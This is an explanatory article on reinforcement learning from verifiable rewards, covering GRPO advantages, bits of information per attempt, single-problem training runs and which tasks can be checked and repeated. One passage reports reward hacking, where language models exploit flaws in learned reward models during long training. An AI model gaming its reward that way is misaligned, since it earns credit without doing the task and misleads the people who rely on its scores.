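# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: sample efficiency and the limits of online use

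## How training on verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models. The model tries a task many times, and a program checks each result. Training then updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the attempts that passed more likely. The method suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or a function that has to pass a set of tests.

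Mathematics and programming are also where this training has helped most. In a review of 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributed most of that year's progress in language models to longer and longer runs of it. But the method is hard to use for learning on the job, as people do. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) gives the examples of building a business and winning court cases. The outcome may take months or years of real events to arrive, and nobody can replay those events a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. The method works poorly in such cases mostly because each update requires many attempts at the same task.

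### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives most of the training settings for a model called R1-Zero, so that model's training run is a good example. Each training step began with 32 questions from a pool of mathematics, programming and logic problems, and the model made 16 attempts at each. An attempt, also called a rollout, is one complete try at a task, from the prompt through the reasoning to the final result. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so 16 attempts at the same question come out differently, and some may succeed while others fail.

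Next the verifier, the program or model that performs the check, scored all 512 attempts. Lambert gives a simple example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models. The task is to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a one-line search extracts the number. The reward is 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the verifier runs the code against inputs with known outputs. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and it depends only on the result, not on the reasoning that led to it. R1-Zero also received a format reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags.

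The scores then have to become instructions for changing the weights. R1-Zero used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the rewards in that group only. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

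Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other results:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
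| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a large push. The top and bottom rows matter most for how much compute the method needs. When the model solves the problem in all eight attempts or in none, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Practical versions, such as the one in *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The rewards then contribute no gradient, even though generating the eight long answers took compute.

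After the update, the cycle starts again with new questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, making about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training did not directly reward long reasoning, but the attempts grew longer and the model increasingly re-examined its reasoning.

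### Why the update points the right way

A verifier returns 1 or 0. That score doesn't indicate how to adjust the model's billions of weights, and a check such as "all tests passed" can't be differentiated to find out. The policy gradient gets around this problem. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions.

Let J be the average reward the model would earn, p the probability of an attempt under the current weights, and R its reward. J is then the sum of p · R over all possible attempts. A change in the weights changes p and leaves R alone, so the gradient of J is the sum of R · ∇p. And since ∇p equals p · ∇log p, this can be rewritten as

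∇J = E[ R · ∇log p ]

where E stands for an average over attempts in the proportions in which the model itself makes them. That average is something one can estimate by sampling: let the model make attempts, and for each one take the direction in weight space that would make it more likely, multiplied by its reward.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, works through two consequences. First, the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the plain version the same number multiplies the gradient of every token, whether the token is part of the decisive line or filler. This leaves little information per attempt. The second consequence concerns tasks in which the model also acts, such as by running searches or clicking through a website. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues,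 2025) treats these tasks as a separate branch of the field. The website's responses also affect the probability of an attempt, but they do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The trainer can therefore work without knowing how the website works, as long as it can try things on it repeatedly.

Training on raw rewards would work in principle, but the gradient estimates would be noisy. With scores of 0 and 1, a failure contributes nothing and every success gets the same push, whether the task was trivial or nearly impossible. Subtracting a baseline, the expected reward on that task, removes much of the noise. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the attempt being scored, because the average of ∇log p over all attempts is zero. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, trains a second large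 network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's mean reward instead.

This saves a good deal of memory, but GRPO runs often use far more attempts per task than other methods, because each attempt is valued only relative to the other attempts at the same task (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per question, DeepSeek-AI used 16, and Kazakov and Javat used 8.

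Training usually also includes two methods to limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability of an attempt far from its old value in one round of updates. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty very low and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many reasoning runs now omit the penalty.

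### What the other training stages do

A language model goes through several kinds of training, most of which work in a similar way. Shao and colleagues describe a family of these methods in one form. Each method takes some text, finds the change to the model's parameters that makes the text more likely, and multiplies that change by a weight. The methods differ in who wrote the text and where the weight comes from.

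| Stage | Who wrote the text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People, mostly on the web | 1 for everything |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model, as demonstrations | 1 for everything |
| Learning from human preferences | The model in training | Score from a second model that has learned what people prefer |
| RLVR | The model in training | Score from a check, relative to other attempts |

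In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the training text supplies the correct next token at every step. This makes them efficient but ties the model to what people have already written. RLVR needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise a good result. DeepSeek-AI deliberately skipped demonstrations for R1-Zero, hypothesising that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. However, the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reinforce. This probably explains why several sources cited by Lambert find such training viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

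He also writes that RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes one or two. The number of passes in RLVR varies widely, however. R1-Zero made only 1.6 passes over its questions, and its repetition came from making 16 attempts at each one.

The most similar method is learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. This method can train for qualities that no program can check, like whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and over long training the language model tends to exploit its mistakes. Researchers use the term reward hacking for gaining reward through a flaw in the check without doing the task as intended. For this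 reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks. It did use them on ordinary requests for the later, general-purpose R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Checks written as programs also have flaws, but usually fewer that a model can exploit over a long training run.

### Where the method came from

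Rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and language-model researchers were trying versions of it by 2022. One early method, the self-taught reasoner (STaR), had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) presented o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning at a larger scale. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave few details of the method. The R1-Zero figures are in one respect better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning, since they compare a single model before and after it, with no other training in between.

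The method's name dates from November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took the usual set-up for learning from preferences and replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. They first planned to call this reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. Lambert explains that this name did not quite fit because many different programs can pass the same tests, so there may be no single true answer to compare with, even though the result can still be verified.

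Their experiment was small by later standards. They used PPO to train on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. The largest model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 59.9 to 67.3, while its average over all their tests rose from 79.6 to 80.7. When they added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, the results became noisier.

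R1 followed in January 2025 with downloadable weights, and *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that essentially every major developer then released its own reasoning model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, the share used for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the share used for reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

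Attempts have also grown longer. In one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field and then merge the specialists' skills into one model.

### On-policy, off-policy, and two meanings of "online"

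The policy-gradient formula averages over possible attempts, weighting each by how likely the current model is to make it. Training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older version of it or from a different model.

The distinction between online and offline training is less clear in practice, because online training can use attempts from slightly outdated weights. For speed, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each update, so the last update used attempts from weights that were fifteen updates old. Lambert and colleagues ran generation on some processors while others updated the weights, which produces a similar lag. Small lags do little harm, and the training formula partly corrects for them by reweighting each attempt by how much more or less likely the model has since become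 to produce it.

Training on fresh attempts seems to help. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct answers from its starting version and, in a separate run, on correct answers from its current version. The two runs performed similarly early on, when the versions were still alike, but later the run on current answers did clearly better. GRPO, which also makes incorrect answers less likely, did better still. However, in that comparison it also used graded scores from a learned reward model, so the result does not isolate the benefit of learning from failures.

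Researchers call training on fresh attempts online training. Outside the field, and often inside it, people take "online" to mean that a system learns while in use. That is learning in deployment, which means updating a model's weights from its work for real users, and it is largely independent of online training. R1-Zero was trained online in a data centre, where the model kept producing its own training data on problems with known answers, with no users involved. Patel's example of learning in deployment is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type. It learns from which suggestions people accept, over more than 400 million requests a day, and what it learns is applied to all users alike.

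Cursor Tab can learn without replaying anything because it has that volume. One employee's year at one company doesn't, and some events in it may happen only once. In the advantage formula, such an event is a group of one, so its reward equals the group mean and its advantage is zero. Unless a baseline comes from somewhere else, the model learns nothing from the event, however well or badly it went.

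## How much a model learns from one checked attempt

Even on a repeatable task, a single attempt teaches a model little. Information theory gives a rough measure of how little, in bits. The result of a fair coin flip provides one bit of information, while a result that was almost certain beforehand provides almost none.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose a model's pass rate on a task is p. An event of probability p is worth −log₂ p bits when it occurs, so a pass is worth −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p). The average over many attempts is

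H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward conveys at most one bit per attempt. Supervised training instead shows the model the right answer. If the model would have given that answer with probability p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits every time.

| Pass rate | Pass/fail reward (bits per attempt) | Seeing the answer (bits) | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | almost 0 |
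| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 98% |

In the bottom row, a pass gives the model 10 bits of information, as much as seeing the answer, but only one attempt in a thousand passes. Each failure gives about 0.0014 bits, because failure was nearly certain. The model would need about 870 attempts to get as much information as it would from seeing the answer once. With GRPO, even this information arrives unevenly, because at this pass rate 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no pass, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

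A pass/fail reward gives a model more information than the correct answer does when the model's pass rate is above one half, and less when it is below. On a chart with evenly spaced pass rates from 0 to 1, each method would therefore be better over half the range, but such a chart overstates how much of training suits reinforcement learning. Scaling laws for pretraining suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same compute, whether from 0.001 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.1. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens guesses a given token correctly about once in 100,000 tries, so it needs five tenfold improvements to become reliable. A pass/fail reward provides more than half a bit only at pass rates between about 0.11 and 0.89, all within the last of those five improvements. Pretraining has to bring the model to that range, and developers then choose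 tasks of suitable difficulty.

Low pass rates also make the updates noisy. In a step of 512 attempts, like R1-Zero's, a pass rate of 0.5 on every task would yield 256 passes, give or take 11. A rate of 0.01 would yield 5, give or take 2, and at 0.001 about 60% of steps would contain no passes. When only one attempt in a group of 16 passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.9. Training then alternates between no signal and a large update towards one attempt, which may have succeeded by luck.

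In pretraining, the noise is instead worst near the end. By then, much of what the model still fails to predict is unpredictable, such as the name of a stranger's dog, but those tokens still produce gradients.

### What a token is worth

These figures are per attempt, but developers pay for tokens. The information gained per unit of compute is the number of attempts it allows, multiplied by the bits per attempt. As attempts get longer, the same compute allows fewer of them.

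The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token of pretraining text in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the maximum. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 late in pretraining, when context makes most tokens fairly predictable. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, puts the usual figure nearer 1 bit. This difference is small compared with the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

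The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. The reward at the end of each attempt provides at most one bit, so Ord calculates less than 0.0001 bits per token. The figure is even lower for long agent tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including input and output. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt involves a million tokens of output, so the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits per token, about 30,000 times as much as the mathematics problems and 3 million times as much as the agent tasks.

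The gap tends to widen during training because attempts get longer. A constant gap would only multiply the compute that reinforcement learning needs by a fixed factor. But if the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of attempts, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

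Schulman and his co-authors show why a model trained with policy gradients learns no more from a 12,000-token attempt than its one-bit result provides. Each update is the product of a direction, ∇log p, and the advantage. The direction depends on the model's current weights and on the attempt, which the model made before anyone scored it, so the direction contains no information about what the verifier rewards. That information comes only from the advantage, which is a single number regardless of the model's size or the attempt's length.

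This limit applies to policy-gradient methods and perhaps not to reinforcement learning in general. A method that also trained the model to predict how its environment responds could learn from an error message or a customer's reply even when the attempt failed. People seem to learn somewhat like this. The founder of a failed company, for example, has learned far more than that it failed. Self-distillation is one attempt to give language models a similarly dense signal.

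Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He suspects that pretraining comes fairly close to its limit, given how large models are relative to their training data. He also notes that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use.

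His other caveat is that graded scores can carry more than one bit. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) suggests that even a little extra information helps. It trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and compared a reward given only for exact matches with two that also gave partial credit. All three worked, but the exact-match reward did worst in each of three repetitions, even when success was measured by exact matches. Partial credit may help by separating attempts in a group that would otherwise all score zero, but the experiment did not establish this, and it covered only one model and one set of training questions.

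### Why a few bits can be enough

By this count, R1-Zero's whole training run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte, yet the model's AIME accuracy rose fivefold. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to the size of the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point with a simpler case, in which picking one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the verifier, but the chosen run may score far higher than the others.

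The usual explanation is that all the bits in a reward are about the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining are about something else. Next-token prediction trains a model on spelling, football results and newspaper house style as well as algebra. A reward for correct algebra concerns only algebra, so a small amount of it can produce a large change in that one ability.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning separates the useful signal from the rest. Attempts at a problem differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't affect the result. One attempt may begin with "First" and another with "Let's see". If the opening doesn't affect success, it appears about equally often in passes and failures, so the updates for and against it cancel out over many attempts. A habit that does affect the result, such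 as checking the arithmetic, keeps receiving updates in the same direction. Supervised training on a written solution doesn't separate the two, because it gives every token the same weight.

If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should need to change very little in the model. Researchers can test that with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, determines how much the adapter can store.

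Schulman and his co-authors trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest standard adapter, which has rank 1 and 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. But in supervised training on large datasets, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The bit count predicts both results. The choice of Llama also matters because many such experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, which were trained on so much mathematical data that it is hard to tell what reinforcement learning added.

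Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, which adjusted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along fixed directions. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The reinforcement learning run involved about 90,000 attempts, but 26 bytes can hold only 208 bits, so the model stored far less than one bit per attempt.

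The result from training 13 numbers may not generalise. With a different test set-up, the untrained model scored 88% on the same problems, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to the prompt or the answer format. The supervised run used ready-made solutions instead of the model's own, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Llama models needed updates about ten times as large as Qwen's, and all the tasks were mathematical. The approach still held up fairly well on harder competition problems, where training 196 numbers gave 87% of the average improvement from training every weight.

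The change is also small when measured in the text the model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a model before and after reinforcement learning side by side on 120 AIME problems. The untrained version wrote the answers, but the trained version supplied the next token wherever their preferred next tokens differed. The trained version supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the 19.3% it reached alone. Just making the untrained version begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

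However, the change was not necessarily easy to find. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit, and the experiment relied on the trained version to determine which tokens to replace. Each borrowed token also influenced everything after it, and the answers became almost twice as long.

A few bits of information are enough only if the model can already almost do the task. Nobody could teach a model English from scratch with pass/fail rewards, because that would take far more information than the rewards supply. For the same reason, developers often train a model on examples resembling the target tasks before reinforcement learning.

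Ord offers a similar explanation for why the method succeeds despite its low information rate. He suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens the abilities it trains but does little for others. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer unplanned abilities than scaling up pretraining did.

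### Training on a single problem

Training on a single problem is the most extreme test of how little material the method needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, starting from a version that already had extra training in mathematics. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and 8 attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts. Training on the best problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems.

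Another problem that worked well asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do everything except, in many attempts, the final cube root, and the answer key was slightly wrong, with 12.8 in place of 12.7. The accuracy during that run shows how quickly the gains came:

| Step | Attempts so far | MATH500 accuracy | Answers in the required format |
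|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 53.8% | 84% |
| 60 | 61,000 | 69.8% | 97% |
| 500 | 512,000 | 70.4% | 97% |
| 1,860 | 1.9 million | 74.0% | 94% |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to finish its answers properly. Before training, it often ended a response by repeating itself without reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement this explained by rewarding any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong. Accuracy still reached 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when only correct answers earned a reward. By that comparison, about four fifths of the gain did not depend on whether the rewarded answers were correct. Putting the sail problem and a worked solution in the untrained model's prompt raised its accuracy to 59.0%.

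The later gains seem at first to conflict with the information argument. Accuracy on other problems kept rising slowly after step 100, although the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time and the reward therefore provided hardly any information. These gains seem to come from an extra training term that favours varied output. Without that term, improvement almost stopped at around step 150. The reward may have served mainly to keep the answers correct while the model tried different ways of reaching them.

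Results were weaker on models with less prior training in mathematics. For a general Qwen model of the same size, one problem raised MATH500 accuracy from 3.2% to 43.6%, while the full set raised it to 57.2%. For a small Llama model, one problem added only 5 points, though the full set did no better. Finding good problems also required extra training, because Wang and colleagues ranked them by first training on all 1,209.

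Zhang, Wang and colleagues later trained the same mathematical Qwen model on problem sets of different sizes (*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, 2026). Sets of 16 or more problems led to nearly the same accuracy as all 1,209, but a set of 8 did not. This is hard to reconcile with successful training on a single problem, unless the choice of problem matters a great deal.

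In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains extend beyond mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 140 steps on one pre-algebra problem. Its average score across mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other subjects rose from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% after training on a selected set of more than a thousand problems. This is weaker evidence against Ord's view that reinforcement learning is narrow than it appears, because a pre-algebra problem contains no chemistry or biology, so whatever the model knew of those subjects came from pretraining. Placing a pre-algebra problem in the prompt, without training, brought the average to 19.4%. The choice of problem mattered here too. Training on a geometry problem improved scores in most other subjects but lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%.

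### Tokens, attempts, tasks and steps

"Sample efficiency" can be measured in tokens, attempts, distinct tasks or training steps, and the counts for a single run can differ by a factor of millions. People who disagree about whether reinforcement learning is wasteful or remarkably efficient are often counting different things.

| Run | Distinct tasks | Attempts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | about 208,000 | 5.3 million | 10,400 |
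| Wang and colleagues, sail problem | 1 | 1.9 million | 1,860 |
| Li and colleagues, pre-algebra problem | 1 | 287,000 | 140 |

The run on the sail problem is the clearest case. It used only one distinct task but a very large number of attempts, and because each attempt could be up to 3,072 tokens long, the total could approach 6 billion tokens. Each step contained 1,024 attempts and eight separate updates to the weights, so the run involved much more training than its modest step count suggests. A report of large gains "within 20 steps" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of attempts per step.

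Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards learns little from each token or attempt, as Ord argues. But the single-problem experiments show that it can work with few distinct tasks and training steps, at least when the model already has most of the ability.

Whether to count problems or attempts depends on which are scarcer. In a data centre, good problems with reliable answers can be harder to obtain than attempts, and a developer can spread the cost of billions of tokens over everyone who later uses the model. When a model learns on the job, attempts are usually scarcer, and even the sail problem took about 20,000 of them to produce the first 18 points of improvement.

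## Deciding whether a task can be trained this way

A developer can justify very inefficient training if enough people use the finished model. Training on 1,000 tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, uses 20 billion tokens. If the model then serves a billion sessions, that is 20 training tokens per session, fewer than most single answers contain. Even with a million tokens per attempt, Ord's guess for long agent tasks, it would be only 1,000 per session. But if one company did the same 20-billion-token training for its own use and ran only 1,000 sessions, it would be 20 million per session.

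The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training. The reading would use up a career, and even then the person could work on only one project at a time. A developer, by contrast, trains a model once and can run as many copies as customers want.

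### How much less data people need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience count as training data, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla need at least a thousand times more data.

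One objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for people. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the training objective and settings. The genome's small size does not rule out the objection, because a few bytes can have a large effect, as the experiment with 13 trained numbers showed. Patel argues more convincingly that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while a fully pretrained model still needs a great deal of new data for each new skill.

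The estimate also leaves out most of what people see, hear and feel. Including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and reduce the gap to about a thousandfold. Patel doubts that this sensory data matters much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But blind people can still hear and deaf people can still see, so their example shows only that general intelligence doesn't require both senses.

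A third objection is that models are still too small. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with his estimate of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model, and larger models do learn more from the same data. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to many pretraining runs, gives an idea of how much this could help:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. When a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that ratio is 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. The model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to 10.

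Even if we accept the sensory estimate and assume an infinitely large model, a gap of about a hundredfold remains. But the formula describes only current kinds of model, and a different design might learn from much less data.

### What a task needs

Spreading the cost over many users helps only if the developer can run the attempts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that this depends on how easily someone can check a result. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some answers are much harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

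Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what counts as a good solution, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests save someone from reading through a program.

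Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, as he notes, benchmarks without those properties rarely become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

Karpathy's conditions, from November 2025, give more weight to practice. He says the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Patel likewise argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to repeat a task, which he calls "grindability", matters as much as being able to check it. For example, a thousand copies of a model can work on the same missing software feature, each in its own identical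 copy of the code.

Combining these lists, and adding that the check must be accurate and the model must sometimes succeed, gives five conditions. Here is how four kinds of task compare:

| Condition | Formal proof | Rebuilding a program | Computer use | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Yes | Yes, against the original | Usually | Yes, if profit is the goal |
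| The check is accurate | Almost perfectly, for the formal statement | For the inputs tested | Varies by task | Luck affects profit |
| A developer can reset and copy the setting | Yes | Yes | Only with imitation software | No |
| Attempts are fast and cheap | Usually | Usually | Often slow | No, they take months or years |
| The model sometimes succeeds | Depends on the theorem | Depends on the program | Increasingly | Too few attempts to tell |

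A formal proof is written in a language that lets a proof checker such as Lean verify each step. The checker needs no answer key, and a developer can run any number of attempts on the same theorem. Models have become very capable at formal proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The weak point is the theorem's formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of five benchmarks that found 4,833 issues, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

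Rebuilding a program from its finished version also fits the method well. A developer can check the rebuilt program by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Patel considers rebuilding whole applications a good way to train coding ability. But the comparison covers only the inputs someone thought to test, so a rebuilt program may pass and still fail in unusual cases.

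Running a business is unsuitable for this kind of training mainly because it is hard to repeat under the same conditions. To give GRPO one group of 16 attempts, as in R1-Zero's training, a developer would have to start 16 identical companies in identical markets. If the companies shared one market, they would compete with each other, and the attempts would not be independent.

### Computer use

In computer use, a model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Patel asked in June 2026 why progress had been so slow when results, such as whether the right item was ordered, are so easy to check. He partly blamed the smaller amount of high-quality visual data in pretraining and the speed with which video fills a model's context. But he thought the lack of repeatable practice was an underrated cause. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would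 detect and block them. Developers could build imitations of popular sites, but Patel thought this would take too much labour until AI could build them.

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to build 94 imitation web applications. One agent researched the real application and wrote a specification, a second wrote the code, and a third tried every button and reported anything that did not match. A trainer can load an imitation mail program with any set of messages, let many attempts run in separate sessions, and return each session to its starting state. Real websites don't allow this, because they require logins, limit how often a visitor can send requests, and have no way to restore an earlier state.

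Wang, Lu and colleagues then had agents write 32,112 tasks with automatic checks for these applications and 16 desktop programs. To keep the check independent, the agent that wrote it could not see how another agent had prepared the correct result. They trained two Qwen models on about a third of the tasks:

| Test | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |
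| WebArena (websites not used in training) | 40.8% → 44.5% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The gains on unfamiliar websites were smaller. Some of the improvement may also have come from supervised training, before the reinforcement learning, on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Expanding from 10 to 80 software environments produced larger gains than additional attempts in the original 10 could.

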